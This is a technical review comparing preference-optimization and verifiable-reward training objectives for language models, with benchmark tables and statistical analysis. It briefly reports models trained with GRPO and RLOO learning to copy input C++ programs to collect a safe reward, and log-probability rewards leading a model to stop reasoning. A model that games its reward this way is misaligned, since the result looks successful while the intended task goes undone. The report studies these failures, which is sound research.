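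Luo and colleagues leave the loss alone and change the optimizer. Their method slightly perturbs the model's output layer before computing each gradient, which damps the directions in which a downward push grows fastest. The standard version of this technique perturbs every layer and nearly doubles the computation needed for training, but theirs adds almost none. In runs with GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, their version raised the chosen responses' likelihood and kept the most likely responses from becoming even more likely. Their proof assumes that the network's features stay fixed and that the perturbation is small and has the right sign. Because the method doesn't alter the contrast, developers can combine it with either a log-ratio or an odds loss.

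## Comparing contrasts under equal conditions

Mathematically, the odds and log-ratio contrasts train a model differently when a likelihood is close to 1 and almost identically when likelihoods are low. Testing whether this affects the finished model requires experiments that change only the contrast. The first evidence for odds, from 2024, came from runs that changed several things at once. In the largest controlled comparison since then, well-tuned odds and log-ratio losses scored about the same on chat and mathematics, but little in those tests would reveal a difference between them.

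### The 2024 case for odds

When Hong and colleagues proposed ORPO, developers usually fine-tuned a model on good responses before running DPO. ORPO merged the two stages, so it applied a preference loss to a model that had not yet adapted to the domain. They argued that a log-ratio loss was too harsh for this, because it would suppress the tokens of rejected responses so strongly that the model's text might degenerate. They expected the odds ratio to discriminate more mildly.

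As evidence, Hong and colleagues gave the simulation and the training comparison described earlier. The likelihood of rejected responses fell faster with the log-ratio than with odds, but the researchers reported no scores for the two models' answers, so there is no evidence that the faster fall did any harm.

A second experiment varied λ, the weight of ORPO's preference term, on Mistral 7B. The chosen responses gained likelihood at λ = 0.1 and lost it at 1.0. At 0.5, the chosen responses gained likelihood while the rejected ones lost it. On MT-Bench, the model trained at λ = 1.0 did worse than the one trained at 0.1 on extraction, mathematics and reasoning, but better on humanities, science and roleplay.

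Hong and colleagues also compared ORPO with DPO on three small OPT models, using a reward model as the judge.

| ORPO's win rate against DPO | OPT-125M | OPT-350M | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 41.7% | 49.4% | 70.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 48.8% | 50.5% | 57.8% |

ORPO's advantage grew with model size, but the two methods were run under different conditions. DPO ran for up to three epochs with β fixed at 0.1, and ORPO for up to ten epochs at a higher learning rate. The losses also differ in more than the contrast. Zhao and colleagues sort DPO variants by seven components, and ORPO differs from DPO in four of them. Only one of the four, a scaling that varies from pair to pair, comes from using odds.

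### How much of the simulation is scale

In the simulation, the log odds ratio spreads more widely than the log-ratio. Most of that difference is in scale, which β can change. If X is uniform between 0 and 1, log X has variance 1, so the difference between two independent draws has variance 2. The log-odds of X have variance π²/3, so the difference between two independent draws has variance 2π²/3, about 6.6. Multiplying the log-ratio by β = 1.81 makes the variances equal.

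| Quantity | Variance | Draws within 1 of zero | Draws more than 4 from zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio, β = 0.2 | 0.08 | 99% | almost none |
| Log-ratio, β = 1 | 2 | 63% | 2% |
| Log-ratio, β = 1.81 | 6.6 | 42% | 11% |
| Log odds ratio | 6.6 | 32% | 11% |

Hong and colleagues plotted the log-ratio at β = 0.2 and β = 1, and both plots are narrower than that of the log odds ratio. Rescaling removes the difference in the tails and about two thirds of the difference near zero. The remaining difference in shape is real, but the argument that a log-ratio loss requires a more extreme gap depends mainly on the choice of β. A developer who finds that the loss penalizes rejected responses too heavily can raise β, so that a smaller gap is enough. The same objection applies to the training comparison, which used the same settings for both contrasts.

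### One protocol for eight losses

In a 2026 ICML paper, Gorbatovski and colleagues at T-Tech aimed to remove these differences. They first fine-tuned a model on good responses, then trained copies of it with eight losses. They removed the fine-tuning term from ORPO and ASFT, since the first stage had made it unnecessary, and added a β to both. Each loss kept its original form of likelihood, either whole-response or length-normalized.

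The main chat experiments used Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with about 208,000 conversations from UltraChat for fine-tuning and 61,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback. A simpler task was summarizing Reddit posts. For mathematics, Qwen 2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters were trained on 53,000 pairs and evaluated by checking their final answers, which removes any bias from a judge model. Each loss was tested with at least six values of β, usually with three or four learning rates. The experiments together took 651 days of computing on a single A100 graphics processor.

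Separating the stages affected ORPO more than its use of odds did. The next table comes from an earlier experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, which used UltraFeedback data for both stages and was run before ORPO's β was tuned.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one stage, as published | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then ORPO with its fine-tuning term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
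| Fine-tuning, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

The fine-tuning term keeps the likelihood of the chosen response from falling, but here it lowered ORPO's score by more than ten points. Without the term, neither loss was clearly better. ORPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.2 points lower on Arena-Hard. The AlpacaEval 2 scores have standard errors of about 0.85, so the standard error of the gap between them is about 1.2 if the errors are independent, which is larger than the gap itself.

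Tuning β then added 3.5 points to ORPO's AlpacaEval score in the main 8B experiment and 8.3 to ASFT's. On the Reddit summaries, it added 7.0 points to ORPO's win rate and 43.4 to ASFT's. A comparison that left β at 1 would have badly underrated ASFT on the summaries, where it can win 87% of the time.

### Odds and log-ratios after tuning

The table gives the best result for each loss. DPO and SimPO use a log-ratio, ORPO uses odds, and ASFT scores each response separately by its log-odds.

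| Test | DPO | SimPO | ORPO | ASFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.1 8B | 26.8% | 27.7% | 28.3% | 20.8% |
| The same, mean of the best three settings | 26.2% | 27.0% | 25.7% | 20.3% |
| MT-Bench, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.31 | 5.31 | 5.52 | 4.96 |
| AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.2 3B | 11.4% | 10.6% | 10.7% | 10.6% |
| Reddit summaries, Llama 3.2 3B | 91.2% | 91.6% | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.2% | 28.9% | 29.7% | 29.0% |
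| Mathematics, Qwen 2.5 14B | 32.8% | 31.5% | 32.8% | 30.8% |

SimPO and ORPO are the closest pair for comparing contrasts, because both normalize for length, use no reference model and compare the two responses directly. They differ only in the contrast and in SimPO's margin γ. With the 8B model, ORPO's best run scored 0.6 points higher than SimPO's on AlpacaEval, but its best three settings averaged lower than SimPO's, so ORPO was more sensitive to tuning.

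Some of that 0.6-point lead may come from the hyperparameter search. On this model, Gorbatovski and colleagues ran ORPO with 24 combinations of β and learning rate, and SimPO with seven. They picked the best run by the same AlpacaEval score they report, and the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates the true value. If every setting were equally good and the errors were independent with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the best score would exceed the true value by an average of 1.6 points with 24 runs and 1.1 with seven.

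In mathematics, ORPO beat SimPO by 0.7 and 1.3 points. But SimPO's best β on both models was 20, the highest value tried, so a wider search might have narrowed the gap. DPO's score on the 8B chat model may also be understated, because its best learning rate was the highest in the range.

These results don't support a general ranking of the losses. In the table, SimPO trails DPO on the 3B chat model and both mathematics models, although *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a January 2026 guide for practitioners, recommends SimPO as the default and says it consistently outperforms DPO. Even losses with the same contrast can rank differently across studies. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO beat IPO after a parameter search on Llama 3 8B Instruct, but in the runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues, which started from the base version of Llama 3.1, IPO scored 28.2% and DPO 26.8%.

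The choice of data may matter more than any of these gaps. The same guide cites a study by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved performance by 8%, while replacing DPO with PPO, a reinforcement learning method, improved it by 2.5%.

### Pairwise and pointwise losses

A larger difference appeared between losses that use only the gap between two scores and losses that also depend on the level of each score. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO belong to the first group, which Gorbatovski and colleagues call pairwise. ASFT, APO-Zero, NCA and Cal-DPO belong to the second, called pointwise. (Cal-DPO is a hybrid, since it adds a target for each score to a pairwise term.)

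The test compares the average of the four pairwise methods with the average of the four pointwise ones. There are 70 ways to divide eight methods into two groups of four. If the real division gives the largest gap, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/70, or about 0.014, which is the lowest p-value this test can produce.

| Pairwise average minus pointwise average | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
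|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | +0.5 points (p = 0.057) | +5.1 points (p = 0.014) |
| AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | +1.5 points (p = 0.014) | +7.4 points (p = 0.014) |
| Arena-Hard | +1.4 points (p = 0.014) | +4.9 points (p = 0.014) |
| MT-Bench | +0.01 (p = 0.443) | +0.25 (p = 0.014) |

The same test can compare odds with log-ratios. On the length-controlled AlpacaEval scores of the 8B model, the two odds methods, ORPO and ASFT, average 0.8 points lower than the other six. Of the 28 ways to pick two methods out of eight, ten give an average at least as low as theirs, so the p-value is 0.36. With only two odds methods, the test could detect only a very large effect. The average also doesn't show that these two methods are the best and the worst of the eight.

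A cleaner test keeps the score fixed and changes only how the loss uses it. Gorbatovski and colleagues ran this test in mathematics with the scores from AlphaPO and from the forward-KL version of f-DPO. ORPO and ASFT are a third pair of losses that use the same score differently.

| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO, ASFT) | 29.7% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 30.8% |
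| AlphaPO | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Forward KL | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The pairwise version did better in every comparison, by less than a point on the smaller model and by 0.9 to 2.4 points on the larger one. Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that the choice of score matters less than the choice between pairwise and pointwise. Their results support this for odds against log-ratios, but not for the forward-KL score, which uses a ratio without its logarithm. Replacing log-odds with that score lowered performance by 2.9 and 4.4 points, more than any switch from pairwise to pointwise did.

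### Bias between prompts

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the pairwise advantage to differences between prompts. A model may give high scores to every response to one prompt and low scores to every response to another. These overall levels don't show which response to a prompt is better. They don't affect a pairwise loss, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the gap unchanged, but a pointwise loss trains the model to correct them.

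Suppose the chosen response scores 3 and the rejected one 2. At β = 1, a pairwise logistic loss raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected score with equal weights of 0.27. ASFT raises the chosen score with a weight of 0.05 and lowers the rejected score with a weight of 0.88. ASFT therefore mostly pushes scores down, even though the model already ranks the pair correctly. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that this uses up capacity the model could have used for harder pairs.

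Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the idea on tiny networks with one to eight hidden units, which learned to rank pairs of numbers. Without a bias between prompts, all the losses did equally well. With a bias, the pairwise losses did best when the network had about three hidden units. The smallest networks showed no clear difference, and neither did the larger ones, which could remove the bias and still rank the pairs. The authors see the same pattern in their language models, where the losses differ little when the task is very hard or very easy for the model, but differ clearly in between. The account is plausible, but they judged the difficulty of each task after seeing the results. Predicting the size of the gap on a new task beforehand would be a stronger test.

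The experiment can't distinguish odds from log-ratios because its networks produce a score rather than a probability, which makes DPO, SimPO and ORPO the same loss. But in a language model, halving both responses' odds doesn't change ORPO's preference term, while halving both likelihoods doesn't change SimPO's loss. For example, if two responses have likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.5, halving their odds lowers the likelihoods to 0.43 and 0.33 and raises the log-ratio from 0.18 to 0.25.

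### A family of reward shapes

*AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the choice between a few contrasts with a continuous parameter, α. Two of ORPO's three inventors are among its authors. AlphaPO scores a length-normalized likelihood p by (β/α)(1 − p^(−α)) and uses SimPO's margin γ. As α approaches 0, the score becomes β log p, which is SimPO's score. At α = −1 it is β(p − 1), so the contrast is β times the difference between the two likelihoods. At α = 1 it is β(1 − 1/p).

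Changing α changes which chosen responses are displaced. Gupta and colleagues derive the condition under which a small step raises the chosen response's probability. This condition implies a threshold for the overlap between the two responses' gradients, as defined earlier for odds. For responses of equal length, the threshold is (p_l/p_w)^α, and the chosen response loses likelihood when the overlap exceeds it.

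| Contrast | Threshold at p_w = 0.45, p_l = 0.9 | Threshold at p_w = 0.9, p_l = 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| Odds | 0.18 | 5.5 |
| AlphaPO, α = −1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Log-ratio (α = 0) | 1 | 1 |
| AlphaPO, α = 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

A positive α protects a chosen response that the model ranks too low. Odds instead protect one that the model already favors, so they behave like a strongly negative α. In tests on Mistral 7B, a slightly positive α gave the best AlpacaEval score, and performance fell faster toward negative values than toward larger positive ones. This is mild evidence against odds, but it is indirect because the study did not include ORPO.

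Large values of α also cause a problem. Gupta and colleagues prove that as α grows, the gradient vanishes for correctly ranked pairs and grows without bound for wrongly ranked ones. For example, with α = 2, β = 1 and likelihoods of 0.37 and 0.14, the outer weight is about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ if the model ranks the pair correctly, so the pair has practically no further effect on training. If the model ranks the pair wrongly, the push on the chosen response is 55.

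With α tuned for each model, AlphaPO reached 45.4% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 8B Instruct, against 42.1% for SimPO and 39.2% for DPO. When a different reward model ranked the training responses, AlphaPO scored 53.0%, SimPO 51.7% and DPO 47.2%. On Gemma 2 9B, AlphaPO led SimPO by only 0.4 points, and on Arena-Hard it scored lower than DPO, 57.7% against 60.7%.

In the mathematics runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues, AlphaPO beat SimPO by 0.5 points on the smaller model and 0.1 on the larger one. SimPO is AlphaPO with α = 0, so a full search over α will find a best score at least as high as SimPO's. Part of AlphaPO's lead in such comparisons comes from having one more setting to tune.

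### Similar scores from different models

Equal win rates don't show that two contrasts teach a model the same behavior. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts. Suppose that on 2% of them, about 16, the model starts with a bad habit that it produces almost every time. Odds should help most in this case. If one contrast removed the habit and the other didn't, and this turned 16 certain losses into 16 certain wins, the average win rate would rise by two points. That is less than twice the standard error of the gap between two models. A realistic effect would be much smaller and impossible to distinguish from noise.

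On ordinary responses, tuning β can hide the difference between the contrasts. In Zhao and colleagues' approximation, the odds contrast acts like a log-ratio multiplied by 1/(1−p_l), which is 2 when p_l is 0.5. ORPO should then work best with half of SimPO's β, and on Llama 3.1 8B the best values were 0.5 for ORPO and 1.0 for SimPO. The prediction holds only loosely, since SimPO's best β was 1, 2.9 and 5 times ORPO's in the other chat and summary experiments. When likelihoods vary little from pair to pair, a suitable β makes the two losses nearly interchangeable. One β can't do this for likelihoods of both 0.5 and 0.95, because the factors are 2 and 20.

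ORPO and DPO do differ on measures other than win rates. Hong and colleagues sampled five answers to each of 160 prompts and measured how similar the answers were, using the cosine similarity of their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning).

| Average similarity | Phi-2, DPO | Phi-2, ORPO | Llama 2 7B, DPO | Llama 2 7B, ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to the same prompt | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
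| Answers to different prompts | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

ORPO's answers varied less than DPO's when the prompt stayed the same and more when it changed. Hong and colleagues take this to mean that ORPO makes answers more specific to the instruction. ORPO's fine-tuning term could produce the same pattern by concentrating probability on responses like the chosen ones. The Llama 2 figures are also doubtful, because Hong and colleagues report elsewhere in the paper that their DPO version of that model wrote text they could not evaluate.

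Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) report a less favorable result for ORPO in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*. They trained three small instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback with six methods, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| MT-Bench | Before training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
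| Qwen3 4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |

They also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that use the model's internal activations to distinguish chosen from rejected responses. On Llama and Qwen, the probes did worse after DPO or ORPO than before training, even though DPO had slightly raised MT-Bench scores. ORPO weakened many internal features that the original model had used, so two models with similar scores can differ internally.

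Sinha and colleagues suggest that ORPO's direct optimization of odds may have weakened the features. But a score of 2.12 looks more like a failed run than the ordinary effect of a contrast, especially as ORPO matched the other losses when Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned it. ORPO's fine-tuning term may also be responsible, since these models already had instruction training that imitating UltraFeedback could undo. The results also don't fit the broader explanation that losses built directly on differences in log-probability damage the model's representation of preferences, because SimPO is such a loss and left the probes' accuracy almost unchanged.

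### Running a fair comparison

To find out what odds contribute, a developer should start both runs from the same fine-tuned model and use the same pairs in the same order. Both losses should use length-normalized likelihoods, with no reference model and no margin, and either both or neither should include a fine-tuning term. The runs then differ only in whether the loss uses log p_w − log p_l or the difference of log-odds. Without length normalization, these two contrasts coincide for ordinary responses, so comparing them is pointless. The starting model also needs adequate fine-tuning. When Gorbatovski and colleagues fine-tuned on only 3% of UltraChat, ORPO and SimPO fell behind DPO and IPO, which have a reference model. About 10% was enough for every loss to come within 5% of its score with the full dataset.

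Each contrast needs its own β and learning rate, chosen using the same number of trial runs per contrast. If the best value lies at the end of the range tested, the range should be extended. The settings should be chosen on different prompts from those used for the final scores, so that lucky trial runs don't give one contrast an advantage.

Tuned runs can still end at different distances from the starting model, and a higher score may only reflect more training. Developers can account for this by saving checkpoints during training and comparing the contrasts at equal KL divergence from the starting model. They can estimate the divergence by sampling responses from the trained model and averaging log(p/q), where p and q are the trained and starting models' probabilities of the whole response. This works even if the loss has no reference model. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted scores against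 KL divergence for all eight losses. Such a curve is more informative than a final score alone, because moving further from the starting model doesn't always help. Gupta and colleagues found that models trained with AlphaPO and SimPO moved about equally far from the original model, and that AlpacaEval scores did not keep rising with distance.

Finally, both contrasts need several training runs with different random seeds. The standard errors on AlpacaEval account for the choice of prompts but not for variation between training runs. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of one point, five runs per contrast give a standard error of 0.63 for the difference, enough to detect a gap of about 1.3 points. Detecting the 0.7-point gap between ORPO and DPO on AlpacaEval would take 17 runs per contrast. A more useful experiment would take less compute and use prompts for which the starting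 model gives a bad response a probability close to 1, since the two contrasts should differ most there.

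## Choosing a scale when answers can be checked

In mathematics and programming, software can often check whether an answer is correct, so developers can train a model without preference pairs. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. This raises the success rate p, the total probability of all correct answers to the prompt, which developers estimate by sampling. Because p covers all correct answers rather than one stored response, it can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Developers still have to choose a scale. Training can raise the average of p, log p, the log-odds or some other increasing function of p, and each choice favors prompts with different baseline success rates.

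### Four functions and their weights

If training raises the average of h(p) over prompts, each prompt contributes h′(p)·∇p to the gradient, so the slope h′(p) is the prompt's weight. The slope is 1 for p and 1/p for log p. For the log-odds, log p − log(1−p), it is 1/p + 1/(1−p) = 1/(p(1−p)). For 2·arcsin√p, the chain rule gives 2 · 1/√(1−p) · 1/(2√p) = 1/√(p(1−p)).

| Function raised | Weight on ∇p | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
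|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| 2·arcsin√p | 1/√(p(1−p)) | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| log-odds | 1/(p(1−p)) | 101 | 4 | 101 |

The gradient ∇p is small when p is near 0 or 1, because it equals p(1−p)·(G₁ − G₀), where G₁ is the average gradient of log-probability over correct answers and G₀ is the average over wrong ones. The total weight on G₁ − G₀ is p(1−p) for p, 1−p for log p, √(p(1−p)) for the arcsine and 1 for the log-odds. Training on p therefore gives little weight to both hard and easy prompts, training on log p gives little weight only to easy ones, and training on log-odds gives all prompts equal weight.

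Suppose an update would raise one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% and lower another's from 50% to 40%. The sum of the two rates would fall by 0.09 and the sum of their arcsines by 0.12, so training to maximize either sum would steer away from the update. The sum of their logarithms would rise by 0.47 and the sum of their log-odds by 0.30, so training to maximize either of those would favor it.

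### Which algorithm raises which function

Developers usually choose an algorithm for its stability and rarely choose h directly. The way the algorithm weights the sampled answers determines h. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out h for several common algorithms.

REINFORCE, the oldest of these methods, weights each correct answer by 1 and each wrong one by 0, which maximizes p, the probability of a correct answer. RLOO also maximizes p, but subtracts the average reward of the other samples to reduce noise. Rejection sampling averages the gradient over only the correct answers, which maximizes approximately log p. GRPO, the algorithm used to train the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which maximizes 2·arcsin√p when groups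 are large. Dividing by the variance instead would maximize approximately the log-odds.

When rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and samples are unlimited, GRPO weights an answer with reward r by (r − p)/√(p(1−p)), where p is the model's probability of answering correctly. The average of r times the gradient of the answer's log-probability is ∇p. Subtracting p from r doesn't change this average, because log-probability gradients average to zero over a model's own samples. Dividing by the standard deviation, √(p(1−p)), then gives ∇p/√(p(1−p)), which is the gradient of 2·arcsin√p. GRPO also adds a small constant to the standard deviation, and a larger constant brings the function closer to p.

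Groups are small in practice, which reduces the weights at low success rates. At p = 0.01, a group of 16 samples contains a correct answer only 15% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups because all their rewards are equal. Davis and Recht's formula for finite groups gives GRPO a weight of about 3.7 at this group size and success rate, instead of 10.

Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. With a single prompt, every increasing function of p is maximized at the same point. With many prompts and a flexible enough model, answering all of them correctly is best under any of these functions. The choice of function can then matter only by changing the path that training takes, or when the model cannot answer every prompt correctly.

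### Training on log p

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for log p, because supervised training already maximizes the log-probability of correct labels. The method, MaxRL, starts from the series

log p = −Σ (1−p)ᵏ/k, for k = 1, 2, 3, …

where (1−p)ᵏ is the probability that k attempts all fail. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Averaging the gradient over the correct answers among N samples keeps the first N terms, and the weight on ∇p becomes (1 − (1−p)ᴺ)/p. At p = 0.01, this is 1 for one sample, 15 for 16 samples, 47 for 64 and practically 100 for 1,024. More samples thus change the function that MaxRL raises, whereas in REINFORCE they only reduce noise. *RL2ML* (2026) keeps this exact match between sample size and objective in a wider family of functions between p and log p.

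MaxRL differs from GRPO by one line of code, which divides by the mean of the group's rewards instead of their standard deviation. MaxRL did at least as well as GRPO and RLOO on every model and task tested. On mathematics, with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it used test-time samples up to 20 times as efficiently as GRPO.

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to graded rewards. Its method, TailRL, treats every reward threshold as a separate test and raises the log-probability of exceeding the threshold, averaged over all thresholds. At each threshold, the sampled answers that exceed it share one unit of credit equally. Suppose four answers earn 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Three of them share the credit for thresholds up to 0.2, and the best answer alone gets the credit from 0.2 to 0.8. The best answer therefore gets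 a weight of 0.67 and the two middling answers 0.07 each, a ratio of 10 to 1. Training on the average reward would weight them 4 to 1.

One test used text mazes and starting models that found a shortest path between about 1% and 0.01% of the time. At the lower end, TailRL learned reliably, but GRPO and RLOO did not. The difference between the methods shrank as the starting success rate rose. In a task that required clicking the right element of a screenshot, TailRL and RLOO succeeded about equally often on a single attempt. But TailRL needed 8 attempts on a 3-billion-parameter model, and 4 on a 7-billion-parameter model, to match the success RLOO reached with 1,024.

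The largest gap appeared in a task where Qwen3-1.7B had to speed up C++ programs. The reward was 0 for an incorrect program and the speedup for a correct one, so copying the input earned 1. Before training, 74.4% of rewrites were wrong, 23.5% were correct but no faster, and 2.1% were correct and faster. The models trained with GRPO and RLOO learned to copy the input. Over 98% of their programs were correct, but their average reward settled just below 1. The model trained with TailRL wrote more incorrect programs but reached an average reward of 2.92, and the best of its 1,024 attempts ran 7.7 times as fast as the original on average.

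RLOO trains directly on average reward, yet its final average reward was about a third of TailRL's. So training got stuck on copying even though the objective did not favor it. This is consistent with Davis and Recht's point that the functions share an optimum, and it shows that the path training takes can greatly affect the result.

### Tests that vary only the weight

*Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis, 2026) compared all four weights on arithmetic puzzles. Qwen2.5-3B started with a success rate of about 2.5%. It reached about 80% with the weight for log p and about 74% with the weights for p, the arcsine and the log-odds. Three runs with the log p weight gave similar results.

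At low success rates, log-odds and log p give ∇p almost the same weight, so extra weight on hard prompts cannot by itself explain the gain. The two differ on easy prompts, where log-odds gives more weight to problems the model already solves. That is a plausible reason for its lower score, though a single comparison can't establish it.

The advantage depended on the starting point. Two other models began at roughly 30% and 38% on harder mathematics, and the weights for p, log p and the arcsine made no meaningful difference to their final scores. (Heckel and colleagues didn't report log-odds there.)

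The estimator matters as well as the function. Rejection sampling has the same 1/p weight as the method that did best on the puzzles, but it ignores wrong answers and did much worse. Researchers also disagree about how to handle groups with no correct answer. Heckel and colleagues found in an ablation that lowering the probability of all the wrong answers in such groups improved results, while the MaxRL experiments went better when training skipped those groups.

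### Rewarding the likelihood of a reference answer

Another approach replaces the checker with a stored reference answer. The model writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability, or log-probability, it then assigns to the reference answer. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) compares these rewards with ordinary right-or-wrong rewards on two mathematics datasets. The paper measures success both when the model always chooses its most likely next token (greedy decoding) and when it samples from its full distribution.

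| Success rate | Greedy: binary | Greedy: probability | Greedy: log-probability | Sampled: binary | Sampled: probability | Sampled: log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, MATH | 42.7% | 44.2% | 43.3% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 34.7% |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 55.9% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 55.4% | 53.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 28.6% | 31.8% | 32.4% | 28.5% | 28.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen 3B, DeepScaleR | 38.3% | 38.7% | 37.9% | 38.6% | 36.8% | 25.8% |

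Success under greedy decoding was similar for all three rewards, but when the model sampled its answers, log-probability rewards led to scores 7 to 13 points lower than binary rewards. A logarithm increases by the same amount when a probability rises from 1% to 2% as when it rises from 50% to 100%, so the model learns to leave some probability on every plausible answer. This makes it less confident in both its wrong and its right answers.

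On long answers, such as proofs, the probability of reproducing the reference exactly is close to zero. Probability rewards therefore barely differ between lines of reasoning, and Llama's perplexity on reference proofs stayed at 3.62. Log-probability rewards lowered it to 3.04, but supervised fine-tuning without any reasoning did equally well. The model trained on log-probability rewards had almost stopped reasoning, with its average reasoning length falling from 474 tokens to 9. The logarithm made learning possible from a near-zero start, but the model learned to imitate the references instead of reasoning.

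The average log-probability reward also differs from the logarithm of the success rate. If half of the model's reasoning leads to the reference answer with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.01, the success rate is 0.455 and its logarithm is −0.79. The average of the two logarithms is −2.36. Training on that average penalizes occasional bad reasoning much more heavily than training on log p would.

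*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) includes a small pilot with four scales. A judge model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, gave the probability that it had written an answer. A much smaller student model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was trained to raise this probability without seeing any correct answers. The table shows the student's accuracy gains in percentage points.

| Reward | Mathematics | Programming | Average |
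|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 21.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Logit (log-odds) | 15.0 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| Probability | 17.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| Binary verdict | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

The probability here is the one the judge assigns to a single answer, not the student's success rate, so the weights derived above don't apply. GRPO rescales the rewards in each group, so only their order and relative spacing matter. The logarithm separates 0.01 from 0.1 by 2.3, but 0.9 from 0.99 by only 0.1. The logit separates both pairs by 2.4. The results therefore suggest that distinguishing bad answers from slightly better ones was more useful than distinguishing among good ones. But the pilot used one random seed, and each average has a standard error of 1.8 to 2.0 points. The lead of log-probability over the logit is about one and a half standard errors if the errors are independent, and the results for the logit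 and probability rewards are indistinguishable.

### Why success rates add up in log-odds

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived how GRPO changes the success rate from one update to the next, and Heckel and colleagues extended the result to other weights. In their idealized model, each update raises the average weighted reward, with a KL penalty of strength β for moving away from the previous model. As in the earlier derivation for refusals, this multiplies the odds of the behavior by a single factor, here e^(h′(p)/β), so

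new log-odds = old log-odds + h′(p)/β.

When training raises p, the weight is always 1 and every update adds the same amount to the log-odds. The table shows the effect of many small updates.

| Function raised | Quantity that grows at a constant rate | Share of the time from 1% to 99% spent below 50% |
|---|---|---|
| p | log-odds | 50% |
| log p | −log(1−p) | 15% |
| 2·arcsin√p | arcsin√p | 50% |
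| log-odds | p | 50% |

Additive log-odds are not a reason to train on log-odds, because in this model they result from training on p. Training on log-odds instead makes p grow at a constant rate.

The result also depends on the KL penalty and on treating each prompt separately. If one logit controlled the success rate and training used plain gradient steps, the log-odds would rise in proportion to h′(p)·p(1−p), so training on log-odds would raise them in equal steps. Real training lies somewhere between these two cases and shares parameters across prompts. On the arithmetic puzzles, all the weights performed similarly until the success rate reached about 74%, and log p did better only after that. The single-prompt model would have predicted an early lead. Heckel and colleagues suggest that the gain came from a group of prompts that were still hard late in training.

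A penalty for leaving a fixed reference model limits the total shift. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that this penalty pulls the success rate back in proportion to its distance from the reference, measured in log-odds. The pull balances the objective's push when the log-odds have shifted by h′(p)/β. When the objective is p itself, the shift is 1/β whatever the baseline. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, uses this result to show that the same β leads to different success rates in different models. Reaching a 90% success rate requires β = 0.23 from a baseline of 10%, but 0.45 from a baseline of 50%. He recommends choosing the target rate and calculating β from it.

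Training on log p instead of p adds most where the success rate starts low. With the β that takes 1% to 8.3% and 50% to 90% under p, log p would take them to 48% and 92%. Under log-odds, no β would keep the ideal model's success rate below 100%, because the log-odds grow without limit as p approaches 1, while the KL divergence needn't exceed −log of the reference model's success rate.

### From success rates to preference pairs

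These experiments don't test ORPO's odds contrast against a log-ratio. Unlike the odds of success, ORPO's length-normalized odds are not the odds of a real event, as explained earlier. Also, h′(p) determines how much weight each prompt gets, while the contrast determines how a step affects the two responses to one prompt.

No function of p controls how probability is divided among correct answers. In a toy example with nine valid sequences, Dymetman trained a model that could not represent all the dependencies between tokens. As he weakened the KL penalty, the success rate approached 1, but the model ended up giving 99.6% of its probability to a single sequence. A preference loss can rank one correct answer above another, which may help or hurt.

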